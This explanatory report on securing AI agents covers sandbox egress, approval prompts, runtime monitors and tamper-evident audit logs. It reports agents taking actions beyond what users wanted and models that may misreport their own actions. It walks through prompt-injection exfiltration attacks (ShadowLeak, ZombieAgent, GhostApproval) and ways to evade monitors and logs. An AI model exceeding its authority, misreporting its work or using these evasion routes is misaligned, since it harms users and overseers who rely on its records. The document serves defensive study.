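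The guide applies these ideas to a coding agent that is fixing a bug. The code repository contains instructions for the agent to install an unapproved software package and turn off a security test. Under the guide's design, the repository's own rules would block both changes, and the agent could propose a fix but not merge it. Network limits would restrict what the agent could send out. The agent might still waste time or propose a harmful change, but that change would not reach the live product.

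The guide comes from a company that sells agents, and it reports no tests of how well its recommendations work. Its reasoning fits the cases above, particularly its warning that a shell combined with unrestricted network access can bypass other controls.

A list of approved destinations can fail because an agent may be able to publish data through an approved service. Such lists often include GitHub. TechRadar's *AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies* reports that researchers at Glow Security found more than 13,000 screenshots from over 300 companies in public GitHub repositories that AI agents had created. Developers had asked the agents to show that a visual change worked. The agents couldn't attach images to a private project in the usual way, so they published the screenshots. A rule that allowed connections to GitHub would have allowed these uploads.

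A permitted network service can become a route out of a sandbox. *OpenAI and Hugging Face Security Incident* (Borah, 2026) describes a case from July 2026. GitLab (2026) points out that any system that runs code behind a list of approved destinations, including the servers many companies use to build and test software, has the same structure. Each service on the list therefore needs the same care as the sandbox. According to OpenAI, its coding agent Codex can record which connections its network proxy allowed or denied. These records can help a company find services on the list that it doesn't need.

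### Two leaks through web addresses

An agent that is only allowed to read web pages can still send data out by putting it in the addresses it requests. In Dongol's example, the data is Alice's account number.

In 2025, researchers at Radware, which sells security products, demonstrated an attack they called ShadowLeak. A single email with hidden instructions made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent request a web address containing private data from the user's Gmail inbox. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company's own network defences could not detect it. Radware reported the flaw on 18 June, and OpenAI told the company on 3 September that it had been fixed.

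OpenAI then restricted ChatGPT to opening web addresses exactly as provided, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*. This closed the channel that ShadowLeak had used, because the agent could no longer add private data to an address.

Radware discovered ZombieAgent, a way around the new rule, and reported it in September 2025. The agent left every address unchanged and conveyed the data through its choice of which ones to open, so a check for altered addresses couldn't detect the leak. Dongol's plan that sends a 1 or a 0 depending on private notes leaks data in the same way. OpenAI fixed the ZombieAgent flaw in mid-December.

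OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 2026) described a stricter rule. An independent program searches the public web and records the addresses it finds, without access to any user's conversations or accounts. ChatGPT can automatically open an address only if it exactly matches one of those recorded. Otherwise, OpenAI's software directs the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning.

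OpenAI found a list of trusted sites insufficient because many reputable sites forward visitors to other addresses, so a request could start at a trusted site and end at an attacker's. The index check instead applies to the whole address, and an address that was public before the conversation began is unlikely to contain the user's data.

The guarantee covers only data in the address itself. An agent's choice between two public pages can still reveal private information, so the rule makes such a leak harder but not impossible. OpenAI also says the check doesn't make a page's contents trustworthy, and a page that passes can still contain an injected instruction.

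OpenAI calls this safeguard Safe Url. Its warning shows the user the information that would go to a third party and asks for confirmation. The warning protects users only if they read it, and OpenAI itself argued against strict lists of trusted sites on the grounds that frequent warnings can train people to click through without thinking.

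## Asking a person to approve

OpenAI's Safe Url warning lets the user decide whether to send a particular piece of data, because software can't determine whether anyone wants it sent. An approval is a person's permission, given during a run, for a tool call that the software would otherwise refuse. It adds a trusted decision after untrusted text has arrived. A policy written before the accounts assistant opens the mail can't name a supplier whose first invoice came this morning, and a fence that revoked the payment tool once the mail was opened would stop every payment. The clerk can look at the invoice and approve that one payment.

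The permission has to reach the runtime monitor by a route that the model can't write to. If the clerk answers in the chat and the model passes the answer on, a hijacked model can send a "yes" that nobody gave.

### Approving a tool or an exact call

Dongol compares two kinds of approval in an assistant that answers Alice's mail. In each round, the assistant reads an email, Alice approves a reply, and the assistant sends it. The assistant's memory holds private data, and no step in its plan sends that data. An attacker's email contains an instruction to send the data, and the model follows this instruction after Alice approves her reply but before the reply is sent.

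Under tool approval, Alice's permission covers the next use of the sending tool, whatever the message contains:

1. Alice approves her reply, and the monitor records that one message may go out.
2. The injected call requests to send the private data. The monitor allows it and cancels the permission.
3. The plan tries to send Alice's reply. No permission is left, so the monitor denies the call.

The attacker receives the private data, and Alice's reply never goes out. Tool approval limits how many messages the assistant sends but not which ones.

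Under call approval, the monitor stores the exact reply that Alice approved and allows one call with that content. It denies the injected call and later allows the planned one. Dongol proves that the attacker then receives only the replies Alice approved, whatever the injected calls try to send. The proof makes the same assumptions as the fence theorem, including that the attacker can't see the timing of messages.

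An attacker who can also time the assistant's steps may learn more, because the outcome depends on whether the private data is identical to the approved reply.

| | Data differs from the reply | Data equals the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Injected call | Denied | Allowed |
| Planned call | Allowed | Denied, because the permission is gone |
| What the attacker receives | The reply | The reply, one step earlier |

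The attacker can tell from the earlier arrival that the two texts match. If the private data is a long document, a match is very unlikely, so the attacker learns almost nothing. The leak matters more when the secret is short, such as a four-digit code, and the attacker can influence what Alice approves, because each round then tests one guess. An application could hide the difference in timing by sending approved messages only at fixed times.

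### Approving the invoice payment

Suppose today's mail contains a genuine invoice for £900 as well as the false one for £4,200. The clerk checks the genuine invoice and approves a payment. Under tool approval, the hijacked model can use that permission to pay the thief instead. Under call approval, the monitor denies the £4,200 payment because its account number and amount differ from those the clerk approved.

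A complete approval fixes five things. The target is whatever an argument leads to, such as the bank account behind a saved payee's name.

| Part | For the genuine invoice | Risk if the approval omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Make a single payment | The permission also works for another tool, such as one that sets up a standing order |
| Arguments | £900, with the invoice's reference | The model changes the amount |
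| Target | The supplier's account | The money goes to a different account |
| Time | Five minutes | An unused permission releases a payment next week |
| Number of uses | One | The agent pays twice |

Dongol's monitor for call approval stores only the arguments and allows each approval to be used once. That is enough for an example with a single sending tool, but an unused approval has no time limit and stays valid until Alice approves something else.

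An exact approval doesn't help if the clerk approves the wrong payment. Dongol's proofs treat Alice's decision as a trusted input, so they don't cover a person whom the attacker has deceived. If the screen displays only "Pay the supplier £4,200?" and the clerk agrees, the monitor will release exactly that payment to the thief. A more useful request would look like this:

```
Pay £4,200 once, before 10:05

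To account:          20481763
Number came from:    an outside email, received today
Account in ledger:   55310294 (DOES NOT MATCH)
Your request:        "pay the invoices that came in today"
```

Trusted software has to fill in these lines from the proposed call, the data's labels and the ledger. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing the data's labels and origin because attackers can't alter the labels. The model's explanation should not appear as fact, since the hidden paragraph has already supplied a plausible one about a change of banks.

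### When the screen and the action differ

An approval can also fail because the software does something other than what it displayed. *GhostApproval*, published by the security company Wiz in July 2026, describes this failure in coding assistants. Wiz's researchers prepared a code repository in which an apparent settings file was a symbolic link, an entry that redirects to another file. The link led outside the project, for example to the file that controls who may log in to the computer. The repository also contained instructions for the assistant to edit the settings file. If the user approved that edit, the assistant changed the linked file instead.

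The tool and arguments matched what the user had approved, and only the target was different. A monitor that compared the text of the approved and executed calls would have found no discrepancy.

Wiz found variations of the problem in all six assistants it tested, and some of them never gave the user a real choice.

| Assistant | Behaviour in Wiz's tests | Outcome by 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Displayed the link's name, then wrote to the target | Fixed |
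| Google Antigravity | Displayed the link's name, then wrote to the target | Fixed |
| Claude Code | Displayed the link's name, although the model's reasoning had identified the target | Report rejected |
| Amazon Q Developer | Wrote first, then offered to undo the change | Fixed |
| Windsurf | Wrote first, then displayed buttons to accept or reject | Report acknowledged |
| Augment | Wrote without asking | Report acknowledged |

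Anthropic told Wiz that the case fell outside its threat model, because the user had confirmed that they trusted the directory and then approved the edit. Wiz objects that nobody can give informed consent to an edit when the prompt conceals its target. Wiz's argument fits the purpose of the prompt better, because the assistant would have no reason to ask about individual edits if trusting the directory were enough to authorize them.

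The companies' accounts of the fix also conflict. Anthropic told Wiz in July that version 2.1.32 had introduced a warning about symbolic links on 5 February, nine days before Wiz reported the problem. But Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected, and says versions from 2.1.173 onwards give a warning.

Wiz recommends that assistants follow any link before displaying the prompt, warn the user if the target is outside the project, and write nothing until the user agrees. The software should also write to the exact path it displayed, because someone could redirect the link before the software follows it a second time. A payment has the same weakness if the clerk approves a payee's name and another agent can change the account stored under that name.

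### How often people say yes

Even an accurate prompt works only if someone reads it. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97 percent. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so these rates don't prove that people are careless. The same users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude Code submitted for approval.

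An experiment that Anthropic commissioned gives more direct evidence. A research company gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. An attacker who controls an agent's calls could exploit this by making the agent request dozens of harmless actions before a dangerous one.

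The testers had no code of their own at risk, so they may have paid less attention than developers do at work. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them pay more attention. Anthropic used the result to justify a change to its own product. Even if developers at work caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve more than half.

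Many people also avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62 percent of Claude Code users have turned them off at some point or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. The second option amounts to a tool approval with no limit on time or number of uses.

### Replacing some of the prompts

A sandbox reduces permission prompts because the agent can act freely within fixed limits. Anthropic found that sandboxing cut these prompts by 84 percent in its internal use. The figure doesn't measure how carefully people judged the remaining requests. The accounts assistant would benefit less, since a payment has to take effect outside the sandbox.

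Anthropic has also replaced many prompts with auto mode, in which a language-model classifier decides whether each risky call may run. The classifier blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. After three blocked calls in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

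The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the text the agent has read, so neither can directly influence its decision. But as Anthropic acknowledges, it can't trace a value to its source. If the clerk asked the assistant to "pay today's invoices", the classifier couldn't distinguish the thief's account number from a genuine supplier's.

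Anthropic also tested the classifier on 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted. The classifier let about nine of them (17 percent) through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as permission for the action. A request to clean up a proposed code change, for example, does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

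In an outside test of prompt injection, no attack succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the classifier helps, because only 0.09 percent of attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded without it.

### Planning to need fewer approvals

A system that tracks labels can ask for approval only when a call would break its policy. Kolluri and colleagues measure how much an agent can do under this rule before it needs a person. They count the policy-breaking calls in each completed task and assume that the user would approve them. The total across all completed tasks is the agent's approval load. The second measure is the task completion rate with at most k approvals per task:

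TCR@k = (tasks completed with at most k approvals) / (all tasks).

Suppose an agent attempts four tasks, completes three with zero, one and four approvals, and fails the fourth. Its approval load is 5, its TCR@0 is 25 percent and its TCR@1 is 50 percent. TCR@0 measures what the agent can do within the policy without asking anyone.

To raise TCR@0, Kolluri and colleagues changed how the agent plans without changing the enforcement software. In Prudentia, each tool's description specifies whether a call has consequences or sends data out. Before opening hidden text, the model has to list the calls it intends to make afterwards. If one of those calls requires trusted data, the model can ask the user to endorse the text. Otherwise it can open the text without asking. In one example, the user wanted a summary of the day's appointments and a link from an email. Neither required a consequential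 call, so Prudentia opened the text and finished without asking for approval.

The table gives the approval load on AgentDojo, averaged over five runs.

| Agent | GPT-4o | o3-mini | o4-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Basic, asks before every consequential call | 59.4 | 48.2 | 48.6 | 52.0 |
| Basic with labels | 39.4 | 32.4 | 34.6 | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 7.8 | 18.8 | 36.8 | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 23.8 | 16.4 | 19.2 | 7.3 |

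With GPT-5, Prudentia needed about a seventh as many approvals as the basic agent that always asks. It completed 79.5 percent of tasks with at most one approval each, almost as many as it completed with unlimited approvals.

With GPT-4o, Prudentia needed three times as many approvals as FIDES and completed fewer tasks without approval (42.5 percent against 50.3 percent). Prudentia's benefit therefore depends on a model that can plan around the rules. The approval load can also make a weak agent look better than it is, because it leaves out failed tasks. When approvals were unlimited, FIDES completed 56.3 percent of tasks with GPT-4o, and Prudentia completed 61.4 percent.

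Kolluri and colleagues did not have people approve calls in these tests. They assumed that a person would stop every harmful call, which the experiment with paid testers makes doubtful. They also did not test whether people judge better when they see fewer prompts.

A low approval load also doesn't mean that the agent asks about the right calls. The policies in these tests would let the false invoice through without a prompt, so the company would need another rule requiring approval for any account number that differs from the one in the ledger. Suppliers seldom change banks, so the clerk would rarely see this prompt, and could check the new account by calling the supplier at the phone number in the ledger instead of the one on the invoice.

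## Keeping a record that a compromised agent cannot alter

If the clerk skips that phone call and approves the new account, the £4,200 goes to the thief. The company may not find out until weeks later, when the real supplier asks for its money. Someone then has to work out where the account number came from, which rule allowed the payment and who approved it.

The assistant could answer these questions, but its answers would be unverified claims. The attacker's text may still be in the model's context. Even if it isn't, the model would have to infer its earlier reasons from whatever text remains there. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) has the harness write the audit record, because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted.

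The runtime monitor is the best component of the harness to write the record, because it executes or refuses each call and so has the exact arguments and the decision. It should send every entry to storage that the agent's code can't change, preferably on another machine. Otherwise, an agent with a command line could edit the record, as Baig and colleagues' agents edited the file that specified their user's hotel.

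### What the record of a payment needs

For the £4,200 payment, an investigator needs at least eight fields.

| Field | Entry | What the investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The clerk | Whose authority the payment used |
| Agent | Accounts assistant, session 311 | Which software requested it |
| Arguments | £4,200 to account 20481763 | What the call would do |
| Source of each sensitive value | Account and amount: outside email | The account number did not come from the ledger |
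| Policy version | Payments policy, version 14 | Which rules applied that day |
| Decision | Held for approval, account differs from ledger | The monitor noticed the mismatch |
| Approval | The clerk, 10:02, with the text on the screen | Who agreed, and what they could see |
| Result | Paid, reference 7731 | Which transfer the bank should trace |

The unprotected assistant's record had no link to the email, and the source field provides one. The policy version matters because someone may have changed the rules since then. The text on the screen shows whether the clerk saw a warning and ignored it.

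*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) uses a similar list. It records the call the model proposed separately from the command the software ran, so an investigator can compare the two. It also records hashes (short codes computed from a text) of the agent's program and tools, so that a later change to either is visible. If another agent delegated the work, the record names that agent and the authority it passed on. AgentCap's tokens, which carry a reference to an audit record, similarly link a grant of authority to its use.

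The recorder leaves out the model's reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that reasoning varies between models and versions, that it may contain private information, and that the model's provider may forbid customers to log it.

### Five conditions for an audit

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out five conditions that a record must meet before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict:

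- **Action recoverability.** The record contains every relevant action in enough detail to reconstruct it. A log that notes a database query but omits its arguments fails this condition.
- **Lifecycle coverage.** The record includes refusals, retries, approvals and handovers. An email that a person approved looks different if the monitor had already blocked an earlier version.
- **Policy checkability.** An auditor can determine from the record whether the agent followed a given rule.
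- **Responsibility attribution.** The record connects each action to everyone and everything behind it, from the tool back to the person who made the request.
- **Evidence integrity.** An auditor can detect later changes to the record.

An auditor checking a rule may find that the agent complied, that it broke the rule, or that the record doesn't contain enough information to tell. Nian and colleagues prove that a rule is undecidable if it needs a field that none of the relevant entries contains. Suppose the company requires a person to approve any payment to an account outside the ledger. If the log has no approval field, the auditor can't use it to determine whether the clerk approved the £4,200, however many entries it has.

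The proof is short because Nian and colleagues define a rule as decidable only if the record contains every field the rule needs. In practice, some cases can be decided without every field. For example, a payment to an account in the ledger complies with the company's rule whether or not anyone approved it. But investigators usually ask about payments whose compliance depends on the missing field.

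Existing logs often lack such fields. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which researchers replayed agent logs through a program that checks rules about sequences of events. The logs rarely included approvals and never timestamps. The program caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3 percent of harmless runs.

### Evidence from code, live calls and missing logs

Nian and colleagues support their argument with three tests, each of which uses a tool they built themselves.

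Nian and colleagues checked six open-source agent projects with Agent Audit, a tool that searches source code for security flaws without running it. It reported 617 findings, including 269 that it rated critical. About 64 percent concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. The researchers argue that projects with such basic flaws are unlikely to produce trustworthy records.

This evidence is indirect, since a project can check its inputs badly and still keep good logs. Many of the findings may also be false positives. Agent Audit placed only 134 of the 617 in its highest confidence category. When the researchers scanned OpenClaw with a later version of the tool, automatic sorting classified 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions broad permissions.

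The second test measured how much checking and recording every call slows an agent down. A program called Aegis intercepts each tool call, allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and writes a protected entry. Over 1,000 calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99 percent of calls took no more than 23.1 milliseconds extra. Language models usually take between one and 30 seconds to respond, so users would hardly notice the delay. Aegis also blocked all 48 prepared attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of 500 harmless calls. The timing is good evidence that such records are practical, but the attacks were fixed, so blocking them is only weak evidence that Aegis would stop attackers who adapt. Aegis records only the immediate caller and session, so it doesn't fully meet the condition on responsibility.

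In the third test, the logs were missing. The researchers had groups of four to six agents write text together, using a secret key to slightly bias each agent's choice of words so that someone with the keys could later work out which agent wrote which passage. This method attributed 82 to 87 percent of tokens correctly. In a test that removed every agent's identity from the text, its agent-level accuracy was 21.5 to 24.5 percent, compared with at most 4.2 percent for other methods. That accuracy is too low to hold any one agent responsible, and knowing which agent wrote a passage doesn't show whether anyone approved a payment.

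Nian and colleagues have not yet carried out a complete audit of a single deployed system.

### A chain of three entries

The usual way to make a log tamper-evident is a hash chain. A hash function H turns a text of any length into a short code, and a good one makes it practically impossible to find two texts with the same code. In a hash chain, each entry's code also depends on the code before it:

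hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ),

where eᵢ is the i-th entry and hᵢ is its code.

A toy function shows how this works. Suppose each entry is the amount of a payment, h₀ is zero, and H(h, e) is the remainder when 31h + e is divided by 997. The assistant makes three payments. Later, the thief's accomplice inside the company changes the second amount in the log from £4,200 to £420.

| Entry | Original amount | Original code | Code recalculated after the change |
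|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | £900 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | £4,200 | 196 | 404 |
| 3 | £650 | 744 | 213 |

An auditor who recalculates the second code gets 404, but the log contains 196. If the accomplice replaces 196 with 404, the third code no longer matches. Real systems use a function such as SHA-256, because the toy one makes it easy to alter an entry without changing its code. For example, changing £4,200 to £3,203 would leave all three codes the same.

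Even with SHA-256, the accomplice can recalculate every code from the second entry onwards. The log then contains 900, 404 and 213, and every code matches. The accomplice can also delete the third entry undetected, because the first two codes remain correct without it. A hash chain therefore exposes a partial edit, but anyone who controls the whole log can rewrite it or cut off its end.

### Signatures, changing keys and outside copies

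If the logging software signs each code, outsiders can check the log, and nobody without the private key can produce a valid replacement. But the company can still sign a rewritten chain, and so can an attacker who takes over the machine that holds the key.

Changing the key after every entry limits what such an attacker can do. The logging software and a separate auditor start with the same secret key, k₁. For each entry, the software computes

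cᵢ = HMAC(kᵢ, eᵢ) and kᵢ₊₁ = H(kᵢ),

stores cᵢ with the entry and erases kᵢ. An attacker who takes over the machine after entry 500 finds only k₅₀₁. Because nobody can work backwards from k₅₀₁ to k₅₀₀, the attacker can't forge any of the first 500 entries. The cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee called this property forward integrity.

The attacker can still write false entries from that point on, or delete the last 200 entries and leave a log that ends at entry 300. The auditor would notice the deletion only if they knew that more entries should exist. The method also assumes that the software erases its old keys. A dishonest operator could keep a copy of k₁ and rewrite the whole log.

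External anchoring protects against a dishonest operator by placing a copy of the latest code outside the operator's control. Suppose the company sends the code 744 to an outside auditor at noon. If the company then rewrites the log so that it ends in 213, or shortens it so that it ends in 196, the final code will not match the auditor's copy. Entries made after noon are not protected this way until the company sends the next code.

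Bindschaedler and colleagues compare several places to keep the code.

| Where the code is kept | What an outsider has to trust | What the parties must agree on in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Only with the operator | The operator | Nothing, but outsiders can't verify the log |
| In a signed summary | The signing key | Whose key to accept |
| In a transparency log, a public list that only grows | The log's operator | Which log to use |
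| With a timestamping authority | The authority | Which authority to use |
| On a public blockchain | The blockchain stays available | Nothing about where to keep the code |

The paper describes a hash chain on storage that can't be overwritten as sufficient for internal audits. A blockchain becomes useful when two companies are in dispute and never agreed on a neutral party. Even then, an outsider needs a copy of the disputed entry and has to know which blockchain account belongs to the recorder.

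### Proving one entry among a million

Software usually anchors entries in batches. A Merkle tree reduces a batch to a single code, called the root, by hashing the entries and then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs. For four entries with hashes a, b, c and d,

root = H(H(a, b), H(c, d)).

To prove that the second entry is in the batch, the company gives the auditor that entry, the hash a and the combined hash H(c, d). The auditor hashes the entry to get b, computes H(a, b), combines that with H(c, d), and compares the result with the anchored root.

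The proof takes two hashes for four entries, and each doubling of the batch adds one more. A million entries need about 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. With SHA-256, that comes to 640 bytes. The company doesn't have to show the auditor the text of any other entry.

### Testing the Agent Flight Recorder

Agent Flight Recorder combines a hash chain, Merkle trees and anchoring on a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 simulated events at ten positions, including the last two. They also tested forks, in which an operator shows two people internally consistent but different versions of the log. The table gives the percentage of cases that each combination of these methods detected.

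| Tampering | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | Chain, trees and anchoring |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Editing an event | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Deleting an event | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Reordering events | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Forking the log | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The hash chain alone missed edits to the last event, or its deletion, because no later entry depended on it. The edits evidently left the later codes unchanged, so the 90 percent figure doesn't apply to an operator who recalculates the rest of the chain. Similarly, the Merkle trees help only if the attacker can't replace the hashes stored for the batch.

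Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for a plain log, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. Signing the anchor for a batch took about 30 milliseconds, but software could do this in the background.

Anchoring costs more if the company wants entries protected sooner. With one event per second and batches of 100, an entry waits at most 100 seconds. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that anchoring 100,000 events in such batches would cost $6,885 on Ethereum, or $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. Batches of ten would cut the maximum wait to ten seconds and raise the price on the cheaper network to $22.95. The researchers measured the required computation on a test network, but the prices are projections.

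Separate fields also made the log easier to search. In a simulated prompt injection, a text search of the plain log for policy checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant. A search of the recorder's policy field returned only that one. The researchers invented the incidents and the questions, and a plain log is a weak baseline, so real investigators may gain less.

### What cryptography cannot repair

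A hash chain protects whatever the recorder writes, including mistakes, but it can't protect an entry that was never written. If the agent pays through a route that bypasses the monitor, the recorder has nothing to hash. Bindschaedler and colleagues can detect a missing batch, but not an event that someone left out before the batch was complete. They suggest that special hardware could attest which software is running where calls pass through, though they have not built this. A company can also compare its log with an independent one. If the bank lists a payment missing from the monitor's log, something bypassed the monitor.

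An attacker can also plant false provenance. The false invoice might contain the line "account number verified against the company ledger", and a recorder that trusts this text could store the ledger as the number's source. In the replay study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, a single planted line defeated a simple provenance check in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. The harness should therefore assign the source itself, based on which tool call returned the text.

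Flooding the log is harder to prevent. An injected instruction could make the agent request thousands of harmless actions until the log's buffer overflows and entries disappear. The monitor could refuse any call it can't record, but then an attacker could stop the agent's work by filling the log. Shah and Kathrotia list both flooding and unlogged routes as open problems.

Harnesses shorten long conversations by replacing older messages with a summary. This is called compaction, and it can remove the context that explains an action. Shah and Kathrotia cite research in which compaction methods kept an average of only 17 percent of users' constraints on one test suite. Suppose the clerk wrote "pay only accounts in the ledger" and the summary left that out. A log of tool calls would show the forbidden payment but not how the instruction disappeared.

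### Recording what moves between steps

Shah and Kathrotia propose to record every transfer of information within the harness, as well as the agent's actions. They identify eight kinds:

- reading a tool's result
- assembling the model's prompt
- compacting a conversation
- saving a memory
- merging memories
- taking an action
- rolling back to an earlier state
- delegating to another agent

Each record lists the inputs and outputs with their hashes and labels, along with any checks and approvals, and belongs to a hash chain.

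In Girrens and Wang's Acme example, a log of tool calls would show only that Tuesday's payment used an account number from memory. With transfer records, an investigator could follow the number from the payment to the saved memory, then to Monday's invoice.

Shah and Kathrotia tested this on 240 simulated runs and introduced a fault into half of them. The faults included forged sources, lost constraints, approvals reused after a rollback and agents that exceeded their delegated authority. The table gives percentages.

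| Type of record | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faulty step identified |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard tracing of the agent's steps | 23.3 | 35.0 | 10.8 |
| Tool calls only | 16.7 | 0.0 | 16.7 |
| Transfers, with exact checks | 91.7 | 0.0 | 91.7 |
| Transfers, with exact and model-based checks | 98.3 | 0.0 | 98.3 |

The links between inputs and outputs mattered most. Without them, the investigator's program identified the faulty step in only 48.3 percent of faulty runs. The exact checks missed constraints that were lost when a summary paraphrased them. Detecting these losses required a model, which an attacker's text could also mislead.

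These results show that the records can reveal the faults they were designed to detect. Shah and Kathrotia chose both the faults and the record fields, so detection rates on real failures may be much lower. The overhead seems manageable, since most records took 12 to 22 microseconds to write and compaction took about 82.

### Wrong names and missing files

Two cases from commercial products show how an unaltered record can still mislead. The first concerns Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) platform for running agents. Its code interpreter runs an agent's code on an isolated machine with its own identity and permissions. Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* reports that someone able to run code there could copy the machine's temporary credentials and use them elsewhere, even if the machine had no internet access.

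AWS's audit log, CloudTrail, attributed the resulting management actions to the code interpreter, so an investigator would have trouble telling the thief's actions from the agent's normal work. CloudTrail also doesn't record who used the code interpreter unless the customer turns on additional logging, which Sonrai Security recommends.

AWS told Sonrai Security that access to the credentials was expected behaviour and that customers are responsible for limiting the interpreter's permissions. AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* confirms that the machine gets its credentials from a metadata service regardless of its network setting.

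In the second case, Microsoft 365 Copilot read files without properly recording which ones. Normally, when a user asks Copilot to summarise a file, the audit log lists that file. *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, by the security training company Pistachio, describes how in July 2025 the log did not list the file if the user asked Copilot not to link to it. A dishonest employee could have used this to read documents unnoticed. It could also happen by accident, and Pistachio came across it while testing its own product.

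Accounts differ on what was missing. Pistachio describes the audit log as empty, while heise online's *AI assistant* refers to an empty log entry. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reports that Copilot's activity did produce an event, but without the file's name. If so, the case is a real example of Nian and colleagues' undecidable rule, because an auditor could see that an employee had used Copilot but couldn't determine whether the employee had read a forbidden file.

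Microsoft fixed the problem in August 2025. Office 365 for IT Pros then made a similar request and found the files listed. Pistachio writes that Microsoft rated the flaw "important" but had no plans to notify customers, who might therefore rely on incomplete records from before the fix. Signing those records now would prove only that nobody changed them after the signing.

Administrative actions can also go unrecorded. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) found that Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, failed to log certain changes to agents' sharing, authentication and logging settings in August and September 2025. Microsoft fixed this by 5 October, but in March 2026 two of the four affected event types were again being logged inconsistently. Companies should therefore test regularly whether known actions appear in their logs.

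Entries can also be lost before they reach the people who monitor them. Microsoft says that customers with auditing enabled need no extra configuration to log Copilot activity. But SANS's *What Your M365 Logs Are Not Telling You* (2026) warns that if a company hasn't subscribed to the right feed, Copilot's entries silently fail to reach its security team.

### When the log holds secrets

A record detailed enough to explain the £4,200 payment contains bank details, parts of an email and the clerk's name. If the software in the NordLayer case had logged complete tool output, it would have copied the company's passwords into the log in each of the ten sessions. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* warns that an attacker with an administrator's account could search audit logs for sensitive company data.

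Detailed logs can also create legal work. According to Office 365 for IT Pros, the law firm Redgrave is concerned that a court could require a company to produce every file Copilot consulted, even one it opened only briefly while searching.

One solution, used by Shah and Kathrotia, is to keep identifiers, labels and hashes in the main record and put the full text in an encrypted or restricted store. Ordinary hashes do little to hide short values. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million possibilities, so anyone with the log could hash them all and look for a match. Shah and Kathrotia therefore suggest HMAC with a secret key.

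Agent Flight Recorder encrypts each event with its own key. It uses a function called HKDF, which derives new keys from an existing one and can't be reversed:

batch key = HKDF(master key, batch identifier)

event key = HKDF(batch key, event identifier).

The company can give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand without letting the auditor read the others. But if a court orders the company to hand over a batch key, the recipient can read every event in that batch.

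Deleting personal data is also difficult, because removing an entry breaks the hash chain. The company can instead leave the entry in place and destroy the key needed to read it. Destroying only the event key isn't enough, because anyone with the batch key can derive it again, and anyone with the master key can restore the batch key. The time of the event and the name of the tool also remain readable. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that this method satisfies European data protection law. Compliance may depend on whether the details that remain readable can be linked to a person.

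Nian and colleagues acknowledge that complete records can conflict with the legal principle of collecting only necessary personal data, and they do not settle which privacy methods would keep a record useful to auditors. Shah and Kathrotia's design worsens this conflict because the company must keep a conversation for as long as the agent keeps any memory that came from it. If the assistant remembers a supplier's account number for five years, the company must also keep the conversation in which the assistant learned it for that long.
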